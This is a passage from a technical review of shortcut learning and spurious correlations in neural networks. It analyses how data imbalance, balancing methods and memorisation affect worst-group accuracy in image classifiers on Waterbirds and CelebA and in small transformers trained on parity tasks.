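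Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core caused some delay. The delay depended little on α up to about 0.8 and then rose sharply. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples instead of fresh ones, many runs ended with a low core correlation.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise comes partly from the gradient threshold and partly from shortcut units being harder to unlearn at high α. The threshold seems unlikely to explain much of the rise. Their main parity experiments used a shortcut of degree 4 (four inputs) and a core feature of degree 10. With about 20 inputs, as in their tests of complexity, the formula gives a threshold between α = 0.52 and 0.54, far below 0.8.

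The slowdown factor fits the pattern better. If learning time is inversely proportional to the core gradient, the core phase takes 1.04 times as long at α = 0.6, 1.6 times at 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. So a slight imbalance may determine which feature the network learns first even if it barely delays learning the core feature.

The order of learning is also less clear-cut for features that networks can learn piece by piece. Qiu and colleagues tested staircase functions, which take the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that learning each term helps with the next. With a shortcut of degree 7 and a core of degree 14, the networks learned both features at the same time. This matters for methods that stop training early and treat the model's mistakes as the minority group. These methods identified the minority well in the parity data, but in a harder staircase dataset of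 limited size, the examples they picked overlapped poorly with the true minority.

To test whether the networks lost information about the shortcut, Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer to predict it from the hidden units. With degrees 4 and 10 and α around 0.6, the predictions got steadily worse as the network learned the core feature. At high α, the shortcut could still be predicted after long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

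The two features mostly occupied different hidden units. One lemma helps explain this by showing that the gradient on a unit's core weights is zero if the spurious inputs alone determine when the unit is active and the rest of the network treats all core inputs alike. Such units continue to encode the shortcut, and a small network may have too few other units to learn the core feature.

The separation also makes it easy to reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut. Before retraining, the average output weight in the parity networks was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for shortcut units. Retraining the last layer to predict the label on the original imbalanced data changed these weights to 0.57 and 0.16. Retraining it on balanced data instead changed them to 0.57 and 0.01.

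## Balancing image datasets

Qiu and colleagues could balance their parity data exactly because they chose which inputs made up each feature. Photographs offer less control because nobody knows in advance how strongly a network will respond to a background feature such as a lake. Most image networks also start from pretrained weights. Researchers can still test the effect of balancing on datasets that label the spurious feature in every picture.

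### Waterbirds and CelebA

The two most common test sets are Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or non-blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of training images with each combination of label and spurious feature.

| Combination | Training pictures | Share of its class |
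|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 5% |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 52% |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 48% |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 94% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 6% |

In Waterbirds, the majority fraction α is 0.95 in both classes, so for a linear model with features of equal size, the initial gradient on the background feature is 0.90 times the gradient on the bird feature.

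CelebA looks almost balanced by the same measure, with an α of only 0.55 if blond women and non-blond men form the majority group. Yet *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang et al., 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 45.0% on CelebA after standard training, compared with 70.0% on Waterbirds.

The majority fraction is misleading for CelebA because 85% of the pictures show non-blond people and 58% show women. With a zero bias, the gradient on gender is about a tenth the size of the gradient on hair colour. Once the bias matches the class proportions, the gradient on gender has size 0.108, which is half the covariance of label and gender, and the gradient on hair colour has size 0.254. The ratio of 0.43 is still well below the 0.90 for Waterbirds, so group proportions alone don't explain why the worst group does so badly on CelebA.

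### Growth that feeds on itself

Deng and colleagues analyse a small convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch of an image. Each image has three patches in any order: a core patch of size β_c whose sign is the label, a spurious patch of size β_s whose sign is s, and a noise patch. Each filter multiplies a patch by its weights, adds up the products and cubes the result. The network's output is the sum of these cubes over all filters and patches.

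Let u be a filter's response to the background direction and z its response to the bird direction. While the pulls on the outputs are near 1/2, one step of gradient descent adds approximately

- (3/2)·η·β_s³·(2α − 1)·u² to u,
- (3/2)·η·β_c³·z² to z.

The imbalance enters the gradient as it does in the linear model, but here it is multiplied by the square of the filter's response, which comes from differentiating the cube. The more strongly a filter already responds to the background, the faster that response grows.

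This acceleration widens a moderate head start until the network learns almost only the leading feature. In their synthetic experiments, Deng and colleagues used β_c = 0.2, β_s = 1 and α = 0.98, which makes the shortcut's coefficient 120 times as large as the core feature's. If a filter starts with equal positive responses to both features, its response to the core grows by less than 1% while its response to the shortcut grows a hundredfold. Standard training on this data ended with a worst-group accuracy of zero. When they swapped the values of β_c and β_s and kept α at 0.98, the network learned the core feature.

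Their Lemma 3.1 states that, for balanced data, the gradient along the background direction is zero from the start of training. The proof shows only that the gradient approximately cancels, because it replaces every pull with a quantity of the same order before cancelling the group sizes. The exact gradient contains the difference between the two groups' total pulls, so random starting weights can leave a small push, as in the kernel approximation. This push reduces any initial difference between the outputs on water and land.

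Balanced training therefore drives the background's combined effect on the output toward zero, but individual filters may still respond to it. For example, two filters can keep responding to water as long as their effects on the output cancel. If imbalanced data arrives later, these responses can start to grow again. A learned core feature slows this regrowth, because a margin of 4 reduces each example's gradient by a factor of about 28.

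### Progressive data expansion

Deng and colleagues built a training method on this analysis, called progressive data expansion. On Waterbirds it works as follows.

1. Take 56 pictures of each combination of bird and background, 224 in total, and train on them for 140 passes.
2. Add 10 of the remaining pictures, drawing similar numbers from each combination where possible, and train for 10 more passes. Repeat.
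3. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set.

The method requires knowing the background of every training picture. It also relies on momentum, a running average of past gradients that most optimisers use instead of the latest gradient alone. This average is meant to still point toward the core feature when the new pictures arrive.

In their main results, averaged over several runs, Deng and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% for standard training and 90.3% for their method. The corresponding values in their overview figure are 72.7% and 90.0%.

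Most of this gain comes from the balanced subset. Worst-group accuracy was already 86.0% at the end of the warm-up, and a network trained only on the 224 balanced images reached 86.9%. On CelebA, the warm-up raised worst-group accuracy from 45.0% to 87.8%, and the expansion raised it to 91.0%.

It is less clear how much the pictures added after the warm-up helped. On Waterbirds, the best network appeared after the equivalent of 8.9 passes through the full dataset, or about 42,700 picture presentations. The warm-up used 31,400 of these, and the rest cover between four and five additions, so this network had seen about 270 different pictures, less than 6% of the training set. If the additions were spread evenly over the three combinations that still had pictures left, α would have been only about 0.53. On CelebA, the same calculation puts the best network within the first addition, and the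 50 pictures in it can hardly explain a three-point gain when the warm-up set already had 5,548.

A lower learning rate is a more likely cause. In the best Waterbirds setting, Deng and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 after the warm-up. When they kept the rate at 0.01, the method reached only 85.4%, no better than the warm-up alone. They don't report a run that continues training on the same 224 images at the lower rate. Such a run would separate the two effects.

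The evidence on momentum is mixed too. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell quickly when the momentum was reset after the warm-up. On the synthetic data, resetting the momentum lowered the result only from 93.0% to 92.5%, while adding all the remaining data at once lowered the result to 74.2%. With the momentum coefficient of 0.9 used there, a gradient loses 99% of its influence within 44 steps, so momentum can ease the transition but can't protect the network for long.

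Deng and colleagues also report results for a method that trains on the full imbalanced data and then retrains only the last layer on balanced data. It reached 90.2% on Waterbirds, practically the same as progressive expansion. It did worse on CelebA, reaching 80.7%, or 88.3% when the balanced data came from the validation set. So equal groups explain most of the improvement on Waterbirds, but the experiments don't show that training must start with them.

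### Subsampling, oversampling and weighting

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared balancing methods on the same two image datasets and two text datasets. They balanced either the classes or the four combinations of label and spurious feature, by subsampling or oversampling. They call oversampling "reweighting", but it changes how often each example appears, not its loss weight. For every method they tried 50 settings, ran each five times, and chose the setting and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

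The table's last column shows the drop in worst-group accuracy, averaged over all four datasets, when only weak regularisation was allowed, meaning no early stopping and a small penalty on large weights.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Drop with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 9.4 |
| Subsampling classes | 82.4% | 79.9% | 8.5 |
| Oversampling classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 6.5 |
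| Subsampling combinations | 89.1% | 85.6% | 1.5 |
| Oversampling combinations | 87.6% | 84.3% | 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 10.3 |

With careful tuning alone, standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, about 15 points above the figure that Deng and colleagues report. Much of a new method's apparent advantage can therefore depend on how well the baseline was tuned. The three methods that use group labels score too closely to rank on these two datasets, given the variation between runs.

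The methods differ more clearly in the last column, where subsampling the combinations kept nearly all its benefit under weak regularisation, while oversampling them lost 12 points. This fits the linear theory, in which the effects of copies and weights fade late in training but removing pictures can change the final classifier. The best result in the Waterbirds column comes from subsampling, which discards 95% of the data and leaves the same number of pictures as Deng and colleagues' warm-up set.

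Idrissi and colleagues suggest that oversampling with early stopping resembles subsampling, because a short run covers all the minority images but only part of the majority. They estimate that three passes on CelebA cover 44% of the majority images. Their formula gives about 44% after one pass and over 80% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

Learning rate matters for the same reason. Deng and colleagues found that group DRO scored 86.7% on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 77.3% with a rate of 0.01, though the second run also used a smaller weight penalty. They attribute the gap to a fast-learning network fitting the small groups before it has trained on much of the large ones, which then dominate the gradient. If all four combinations appear equally often, one pass of 4,795 draws includes each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times, but only about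 29% of the images of landbirds on land.

### When balancing the classes backfires

Class balancing needs no group labels, but on Waterbirds it leaves α at 0.95, as in the earlier example of class weights. Subsampling landbirds to the number of waterbirds also removes about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water. The initial push toward the background stays the same, but the number of images whose background does not match the bird falls from 240 to about 112. In the table above, worst-group accuracy fell by three points.

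The same subsampling keeps all the blond men in CelebA and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues found that it improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They consider subsampling classes risky when the larger class contains a small minority group. Based on the majority fraction, one would have expected the opposite results, since class balancing leaves that fraction at 0.95 in Waterbirds and raises it from 0.55 to 0.71 in CelebA.

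LaBonte and colleagues also tested oversampling the smaller class and giving it more weight in the loss. Unlike Idrissi and colleagues, they used standard settings and trained until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA, both methods helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed and was no better than without balancing. They suspect that the network overfits to the blond men. With oversampling, each blond man appears about 67 times over their 20 passes through the data, and each non-blond person about 12 times. Early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop usually requires validation data with group labels.

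Their remedy combines two methods. On Waterbirds, they kept two landbirds for every waterbird and then drew the two classes equally often. This gave 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% for oversampling alone. On CelebA, the combination reduced the collapse, but plain subsampling remained the best class-balancing method, with 74.1%.

### Small subsets, and how few pictures can tip them

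Fazla and Hashemi use their separate difficulty scores for birds and backgrounds to select a small training set without group labels. They first choose pictures whose background poorly predicts the label, most of which belong to the minority group. They then fill the remaining places with pictures from the rest of the data.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for networks trained on different parts of the data.

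| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pictures, classes balanced | 81.2% |
| All pictures, combinations balanced | 90.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% |
| 10% selected by Fazla and Hashemi's scores | 91.9% |
| 10% drawn to balance the combinations | 92.7% |

The selected subset beats class-balanced training on all the data by 10.8 points according to the paper's table, though the gain is listed as 11.33 points in one place in the text and 10.44 in another. On Waterbirds, the scoring method did no better than drawing a balanced subset at random, so its main benefit there is approximating balance without group labels. The choice of images seems to matter more on MetaShift, another photograph dataset, where the selected subset reached 79.4% and the balanced subset 70.1%.

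Fazla and Hashemi leave out majority pictures whose core features are hard to learn when the subset is large enough to allow it. They cite a 2025 study by Mulchandani and Kim, *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, which found that a small number of pictures with an easy shortcut and a hard-to-learn core feature can make a network rely mainly on the shortcut.

In principle, two extra majority pictures could be enough to make the shortcut grow faster than the core feature at the start of training in the cubic network. With equal starting responses, this happens when β_s³(2α − 1) > β_c³. For the feature sizes in the synthetic experiments, this requires an imbalance, 2α − 1, above 0.008. Adding two majority pictures to 224 balanced ones gives an imbalance of 0.0088. Once the network has learned the core feature, the same two pictures would have a much weaker effect.

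Removing the images that caused a network to learn a spurious pattern may not make it unlearn the pattern. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned such a pattern from a few training examples. After 70 more passes through the data without those examples, the networks responded to the pattern about as strongly as before on all three datasets tested. This is probably because the networks already fit the remaining examples, so those examples produce little gradient in any direction, including the one that would remove the pattern.

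### Memorised minority pictures

Puli and colleagues' linear model kept relying on the shortcut because it could fit each minority example using that example's own noise. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model at α = 0.9, with and without the noise inputs.

Without them, the model learned the shortcut first and then shifted to the core feature. With them, it memorised the minority examples, which removed the need to learn the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

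Bayat and colleagues' theorem extends this result to data that is almost balanced. It requires only α > 0.501, whereas Puli and colleagues' proof requires a minority below a tenth of the data. In the limit of many examples, the model then fits all its training data but predicts new examples from the shortcut alone.

However, the theorem's printed conditions look too weak. They require only that the number of noise inputs be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples. A linear model with far fewer weights than examples can't fit all of them and still fail often on new examples from the same source, so the number of noise inputs must be at least comparable to the number of examples.

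Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a model's probability for the correct label of a training image depends on having that image in the training set. After standard training on Waterbirds, this dependence was higher for the minority groups, as expected if the model memorised those groups' images.

Other evidence suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) reduces the features of a trained network to the few directions in which they vary most. A classifier with so few inputs has little capacity to memorise individual pictures, yet subsampling still gave better worst-group accuracy than standard training on Waterbirds.

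Bayat and colleagues' method also removes the initial gradient toward the shortcut, although they don't present it that way. They first use a network to predict class probabilities for each image that it wasn't trained on. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities to a new network's outputs during training.

Suppose the held-out predictions depend only on the background and give probability α to the matching label. A new network with zero outputs is then in the same position as the untrained part of Qiu and colleagues' network after the other part has learned the shortcut. The two groups' gradient contributions along the background feature cancel, and this requires neither equal group counts nor group labels.

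With group labels only in the validation data, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. The added term is fixed, so its effect should fade at large margins, as the effect of a loss weight does, and Bayat and colleagues stop training early.

### What equal counts leave unequal

Fazla and Hashemi's networks still had large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy after training on all the data with the combinations balanced.

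| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2% | 90.0% |
| Coloured digits | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| MetaShift | 88.5% | 75.7% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 74.5% |

An accuracy gap between groups may arise because some groups are harder to classify, so it does not prove that the network still uses the shortcut. Giving groups equal total weight does not make them equally difficult or equally varied. Repeating or reweighting images in Waterbirds still leaves only 56 distinct images of waterbirds on land, compared with 1,057 on water.

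Balancing should also work better in Waterbirds than in CelebA. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are artificial, so the birds in the majority and minority groups should be much alike. Swapping the backgrounds would then leave balanced data nearly unchanged, as the symmetry argument requires. In CelebA, blond men and blond women may differ in hair length, make-up and lighting as well as in gender. Equal numbers in all four groups would balance the gender label but not necessarily these other cues. Even a cue that appears equally often in both classes can be stronger in one of them.

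LaBonte and colleagues looked for differences of this kind inside trained networks. For each group, they measured how much the last hidden layer's activations varied along their most variable direction. Within each class, the minority group varied at least as much as the majority group in all but one case. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the largest ratio of minority to majority variation also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. They trained the networks with balanced classes but unequal groups, so the minority groups' greater variation might result from having fewer pictures.

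### Networks that have already seen water

The image experiments of Deng, Idrissi, LaBonte and their colleagues all use networks pretrained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so the networks could already detect many features before training on birds or hair colour began.

Balanced data can still give zero initial gradient on the background when the model is pretrained. Fine-tuning usually adds a new last layer on top of the pretrained features. If this layer starts at zero, the first step is the same as for a linear classifier on those features, so the background's contributions to the gradient still cancel.

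Pretraining determines the relative size of the features, and therefore how much imbalance the network can tolerate. For example, if the background feature is five times as large as the bird feature, it contributes more to the output after one step whenever α exceeds 0.52. A new layer with random weights is a further complication, because a large background feature then makes the starting outputs differ between water and land.

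Fazla and Hashemi give some evidence that backgrounds are prominent in pretrained features. They compared Waterbirds pictures using CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. In their examples, the pictures that CLIP represents as most similar have similar backgrounds but quite different birds. They chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs do not measure how common the pattern is.

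Pretrained features can also make the core feature easier to use. Retraining only the last layer works well on Waterbirds, which implies that the layers below already distinguish the birds well, even after training on imbalanced data. LaBonte and colleagues found that, with a suitable form of class balancing, larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data. Without class balancing, or with the wrong form, larger networks did no better or did worse. Sagawa and colleagues did not balance the classes in their 2020 experiments, and widening the network lowered worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

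## Small transformers for which balance gave the worst result

The image experiments used pretrained networks whose features already distinguished the birds well. Balancing the data could therefore remove the gradient toward the background and still leave a strong signal for the core feature. In July 2026, Chou and Hoang tested a much less favourable case. They trained small transformers from random weights, with a parity as the core feature. A parity gives gradient descent very little signal at first. The two-layer networks did best on imbalanced data and worst on balanced data.

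### Odd and even sums

Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (odd or even). The shortcut is the parity of the largest number in one version of the task and the parity of the first number in another. For example, 3, 14, 8, 5 and 2 have an even sum, 32. The largest number is also even, so this sequence belongs to the majority group in the first version. The first number is odd, so the sequence belongs to the minority group in the second.

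A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads in each layer pass information between positions, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each position. Chou and Hoang's networks had one or two layers, with one or two heads per layer.

They trained every network at α = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for 15,000 passes through the data, with 30 random seeds per setting. They then tested on two sets of new sequences, one in which the shortcut always matches the label and one in which it never does. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. A run counted as generalising if it reached 100% on the second set at any point, so one run that peaked at 99.95% did not count.

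The table shows the share of runs that generalised when the shortcut was the parity of the largest number.

| Network | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Imbalance hurt the smallest network and helped the largest. With the first number as the shortcut, the largest network's success rate again rose from 0% at balance to 77% at α = 0.9. Thirty runs are enough to rule out chance for a gap this large, although with 0 successes in 30, the true rate at balance could still be as high as about 10%.

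A network must reach high accuracy to count as generalising, but it doesn't have to stay there for long. With a larger penalty on the weights, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached 100% at α = 0.9, but 15 of them later went back to relying on the shortcut. Only 6 of the 30 (20%) kept the true rule.

Balance also does not always harm these networks. When Chou and Hoang used only the numbers from 0 to 10, the largest network generalised in all 10 runs at every α, including 0.5. The failure at balance therefore depends on how hard the core feature is for the network.

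### Two gradients that nearly cancel

Chou and Hoang computed the gradient of the loss separately on each group's test set. For the largest network trained on balanced data, the two gradients had almost the same size, with a ratio of 0.99. When they conflicted most, they pointed in almost opposite directions (their cosine was close to −1).

The linear classifier helps interpret this cosine. With a spurious input of size B, a majority example pushes the core and spurious weights by 1/2 and B/2 at the start, and a minority example pushes them by 1/2 and −B/2. The cosine between these pushes is

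(1 − B²)/(1 + B²),

which is 0 for B = 1 and −0.98 for B = 10. A cosine near −1 therefore means that the shortcut accounts for nearly all of each group's gradient and the core feature for very little. On balanced data the shortcut parts cancel and only the small core part remains. With B = 10, the average gradient is a tenth the size of either group's gradient.

In the transformers, the strong opposition disappeared later in training, but the balanced runs still did not generalise. Chou and Hoang conclude that the conflict itself does not stop these networks from generalising.

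Ordinary data also produces opposing gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers on small photographs, where a bright blue sky usually means a plane but sometimes a bird. Early in training, the network moves to a point where the gradients from planes against the sky balance those from other objects against it. They found similar pairs of groups in transformers trained on text, such as passages in which a colon precedes "the" and passages in which it precedes a new line. Training creates this balance by adjusting the outputs until the two groups' total gradients cancel, so the groups need not be equal in size.

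### After the network has learned the shortcut

At α = 0.9, the two-layer networks that generalised did so in two phases. They first learned the shortcut, so their accuracy was near-perfect on sequences where the shortcut matched the label and near zero on sequences where it contradicted the label. Accuracy on the contradicting sequences began to rise toward 100% after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes, while accuracy on the matching sequences stayed at about 99%.

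Chou and Hoang propose that the first phase makes the second possible. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples, they produce little gradient, so most of it comes from the minority examples. A two-layer network can use this gradient to learn the true rule in its second layer while keeping the shortcut in its first, but a one-layer network lacks the capacity for both.

Fazla and Hashemi prove that a similar shift begins immediately in wide networks. The majority margin's growth always slows, while the minority margin's growth can speed up if the shortcut is strong enough.

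The measured gradients need careful interpretation, because a dominant minority gradient does not by itself mean that the network is moving away from the shortcut. When training comes to rest, the two groups' average gradients satisfy

α·g_maj + (1 − α)·g_min = 0,

so the minority gradient is α/(1 − α) times as large as the majority gradient and points the opposite way. At α = 0.9 that ratio is 9. Chou and Hoang treat 9 as a floor that follows from the number of examples. It is also the ratio that a network stuck on the shortcut would have.

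The third column below multiplies each measured ratio by 1/9, the relative size of the minority group. This gives the minority's total contribution relative to the majority's, assuming the measured gradients are averages over the examples.

| Network at α = 0.9 | Minority gradient ÷ majority gradient | Same ratio for the group totals | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0% |
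| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10.6 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 26.7 | 3.0 | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 16.8 | 1.9 | 77% |

In the smallest network the totals cancel, as expected for a network that has stopped learning. In the two-layer networks the minority has the larger total. However, a few extreme runs inflate the figure of 26.7. The median for that network is 12.1, or 1.3 for the group totals. The network with the highest average ratio generalised less often than the largest network, so the ratio doesn't predict success very well.

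The shift toward the minority comes with a weaker total signal for the core feature. A fully learned shortcut at α = 0.9 reduces the core gradient to 36% of its value without the shortcut, according to the slowdown factor of Qiu and colleagues. So if saturation helps the transformers, it must do so by changing which parts of the network learn.

### Starvation, memorisation or a new rule

In gradient starvation, the same fading of the majority gradient keeps a network from learning further features. In a small example from *Gradient Starvation*, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in the plane. When a slight shift of the points made them linearly separable, the network used only the horizontal feature. Without the shift, it used both, because examples that the first feature cannot classify keep producing gradients. The minority group does the same in Chou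 and Hoang's data.

These gradients may still lead to memorisation, as they did in the linear model of Bayat and colleagues. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical for memorising minority examples and has little effect on the majority. Chou and Hoang's successful networks must have done more than memorise, since they classified new minority sequences perfectly. Their experiments don't establish why the minority gradient led to a general rule instead of memorisation.

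The networks' attention weights fit the idea that the true rule displaces the shortcut. Among the largest networks trained at α = 0.9, the final attention weight on the largest number averaged 0.22 in those that generalised and 0.62 in those that did not. Chou and Hoang note that this is only an association, because they did not force the attention weight down to see whether the network would then generalise.

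Switching off the attention heads in networks trained with the first number as the shortcut raised accuracy on contradicting sequences by 42 percentage points in the smallest network, which was stuck on the shortcut, and lowered it by 28 points in the largest network after it had generalised. So attention helped implement the shortcut in the smallest network and the true rule in the largest, though this does not explain how the change from shortcut to rule came about.

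Balance did not entirely prevent useful heads from forming, which fits the proposed mechanism less well than the other results do. In 23 of the 30 balanced runs of the largest network, at least one head eventually contributed to correct answers on both test sets, although none of these runs generalised.

### The balance point for more than two classes

With more than two classes, the point where the push vanishes is no longer one half. Suppose a classifier has one score for each of K classes and converts the scores into probabilities. The shortcut s now names a class, and the spurious weight w_s is added to the score of that class. Raising w_s helps when s is the correct class and hurts otherwise, and with cross-entropy loss the push on it is

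−∂L/∂w_s = P(s = y) − E[p_s],

where p_s is the probability that the model assigns to the class named by the shortcut. If all scores start at zero, every class has probability 1/K. Writing α for the agreement rate P(s = y), the initial push is

α − 1/K.

For K = 2 this is α − 1/2, the same as in the linear classifier with two inputs. For K = 3, the push is zero when the shortcut agrees with the label in a third of the examples. Below that rate the push is negative, so the network learns that the class indicated by the shortcut is probably wrong.

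This formula covers a single weight. With three classes, a shortcut with an agreement rate of 1/3 could still be useful if all the disagreeing examples fell into the same wrong class, such as the class after the one the shortcut indicates. Every possible weight on the shortcut has zero gradient only if all the labels are equally common for each value of the shortcut.

To test three classes, Chou and Hoang used the sum's remainder after division by 3 as the label. The shortcut was the remainder of either the first or the largest number. The table gives the share of runs in which the two-layer, two-head network generalised.

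| Agreement rate α | Initial push α − 1/3 | First number as shortcut | Largest number as shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.18 | 93% | 27% |
| 0.33 | about 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 90% | 17% |

Chou and Hoang point out that with three classes, success depended on how far the agreement rate was from 1/3, in either direction. An agreement rate of 0.50 gave the worst result with two classes but one of the best with three. This is good evidence that the worst rate is the one at which the shortcut carries no information, not the one at which the two groups are equal in size.

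Network size has a less consistent effect. With the largest number as the shortcut, the smallest network generalised in 50% of runs at α = 0.50, more often than any two-layer network on this task. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. The smallest network also did worst at α = 0.33, where it generalised in 7% of runs.

The three-class results also raise a problem for the idea that the minority gradient has to dominate. At α = 0.50, the agreeing and disagreeing groups are equally large, so the gradient ratio expected from group sizes is 1. The balanced two-class runs had the same ratio and all failed, but 90% of the three-class runs generalised. Saturation of the shortcut could still matter, but only through an effect that group sizes do not predict.

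### Does the shortcut teach part of the answer?

A simpler explanation is that using the shortcut requires part of the skill that the network needs for the full task. To find the parity of a sum, a network has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones. If the five numbers are random, the parity of any one of them is uncorrelated with the label, so balanced data gives no direct signal for learning to do this. When the first number is the shortcut, its parity has a correlation of 2α − 1 with the label. Learning the shortcut therefore teaches the network to recognise odd numbers, which may help with the other four numbers because a transformer uses the same embeddings at every position.

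Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. They scored how well the heads' outputs distinguished odd from even numbers (the highest possible score was 0.867). When the largest network at α = 0.9 relied most on the shortcut, its score was already 0.80, compared with 0.29 in balanced training. The explanation also covers agreement rates below 1/3 in the three-class task, because learning that the shortcut is usually wrong still requires computing a remainder.

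Earlier work on parities also found that a small correlation can make a hard feature learnable. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer on a parity. The network failed completely when the inputs were uniformly random, but learned the parity perfectly when they were biased so that each relevant input correlated with the label. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that such a bias turns a parity into a staircase, a function that a network can learn in steps. Chou and Hoang's imbalance creates a direct correlation for only one of the five numbers, so it produces at most a partial staircase.

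The choice of data can matter just as much for transformers. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) trained a transformer to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 257. With a standard setup, 1.3% of its answers were within a small tolerance of the correct one. Changing both the data distribution and the loss raised this to 99.8%.

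The shared skill might also explain why Qiu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their parity data, where greater imbalance delayed learning of the core feature. Their core feature and shortcut used separate inputs, so learning one did little to help the network learn the other. The architectures and training data also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Two experiments could help separate the explanations. The first would replace the shortcut with an extra symbol unrelated to odd and even numbers. If imbalance still helped, the shared skill could not be the reason. The second would keep α = 0.9 but multiply the loss on minority examples by 9, making the effective majority fraction 0.5. If imbalance helps because of the initial push, these networks should do about as badly as those trained on balanced data. Chou and Hoang did not test loss weights, group DRO or subsampling,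 so their results do not show that these methods would fail.

### Similar results in other transformers

The closest independent result comes from Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Each sequence included four solved examples that showed which rule applied. When the two rules were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 networks learned to choose the right rule for new sequences. When one rule applied to 90% of sequences at the start of training and its share gradually fell to 50%, all 100 did.

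All five networks also succeeded with a constant 15:85 mixture, as did all five with 85:15, so the gradual change was not essential. With new sequences at every pass, none of 20 networks succeeded with balanced data, compared with 19 of 20 with the imbalanced start, so memorising a fixed training set was not the only problem with balance.

Here the shortcut is a fixed preference for one of the two rules. The balanced networks quickly learned to output either the first or the last symbol, so they could copy, but most never learned when to output which. A missing skill, which might explain Chou and Hoang's results, is therefore a less plausible explanation here.

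The imbalanced networks instead used different parts for the two rules. Disabling attention in the second layer reduced accuracy on the first-symbol rule to 2% but left accuracy on the last-symbol rule at 99%. In the balanced networks that succeeded, disabling it reduced accuracy on both rules. This supports Chou and Hoang's suggestion that learning one rule early lets a different part of the network specialise in the other rule.

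*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trade-off in transformers trained on invented biographies. Performance stayed flat for a long time before the models began to learn about individual people. If some people appeared more often than others, this plateau was shorter, but the models learned more slowly about the rarer people afterward. Changing the mixture during training worked better than any fixed mixture tested. The imbalance here is in how often people appear, and the data contain no shortcut that contradicts a true rule.

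But imbalance toward something easy does not reliably help transformers learn something hard. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) mixed sequences in which each item depends only on the previous one with sequences in which each item depends on the previous three. The more the simple sequences outnumbered the complex ones, the longer transformers took to learn the complex ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers often fail to learn very complex parities when shortcuts are present.

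There is less evidence from large language models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The higher share often reduced accuracy, but on arithmetic problems accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. These shares are not majority fractions, though. In many tasks the pattern appeared only in correct answers, so even the 10% setting favoured the shortcut, and there was no balanced setting.

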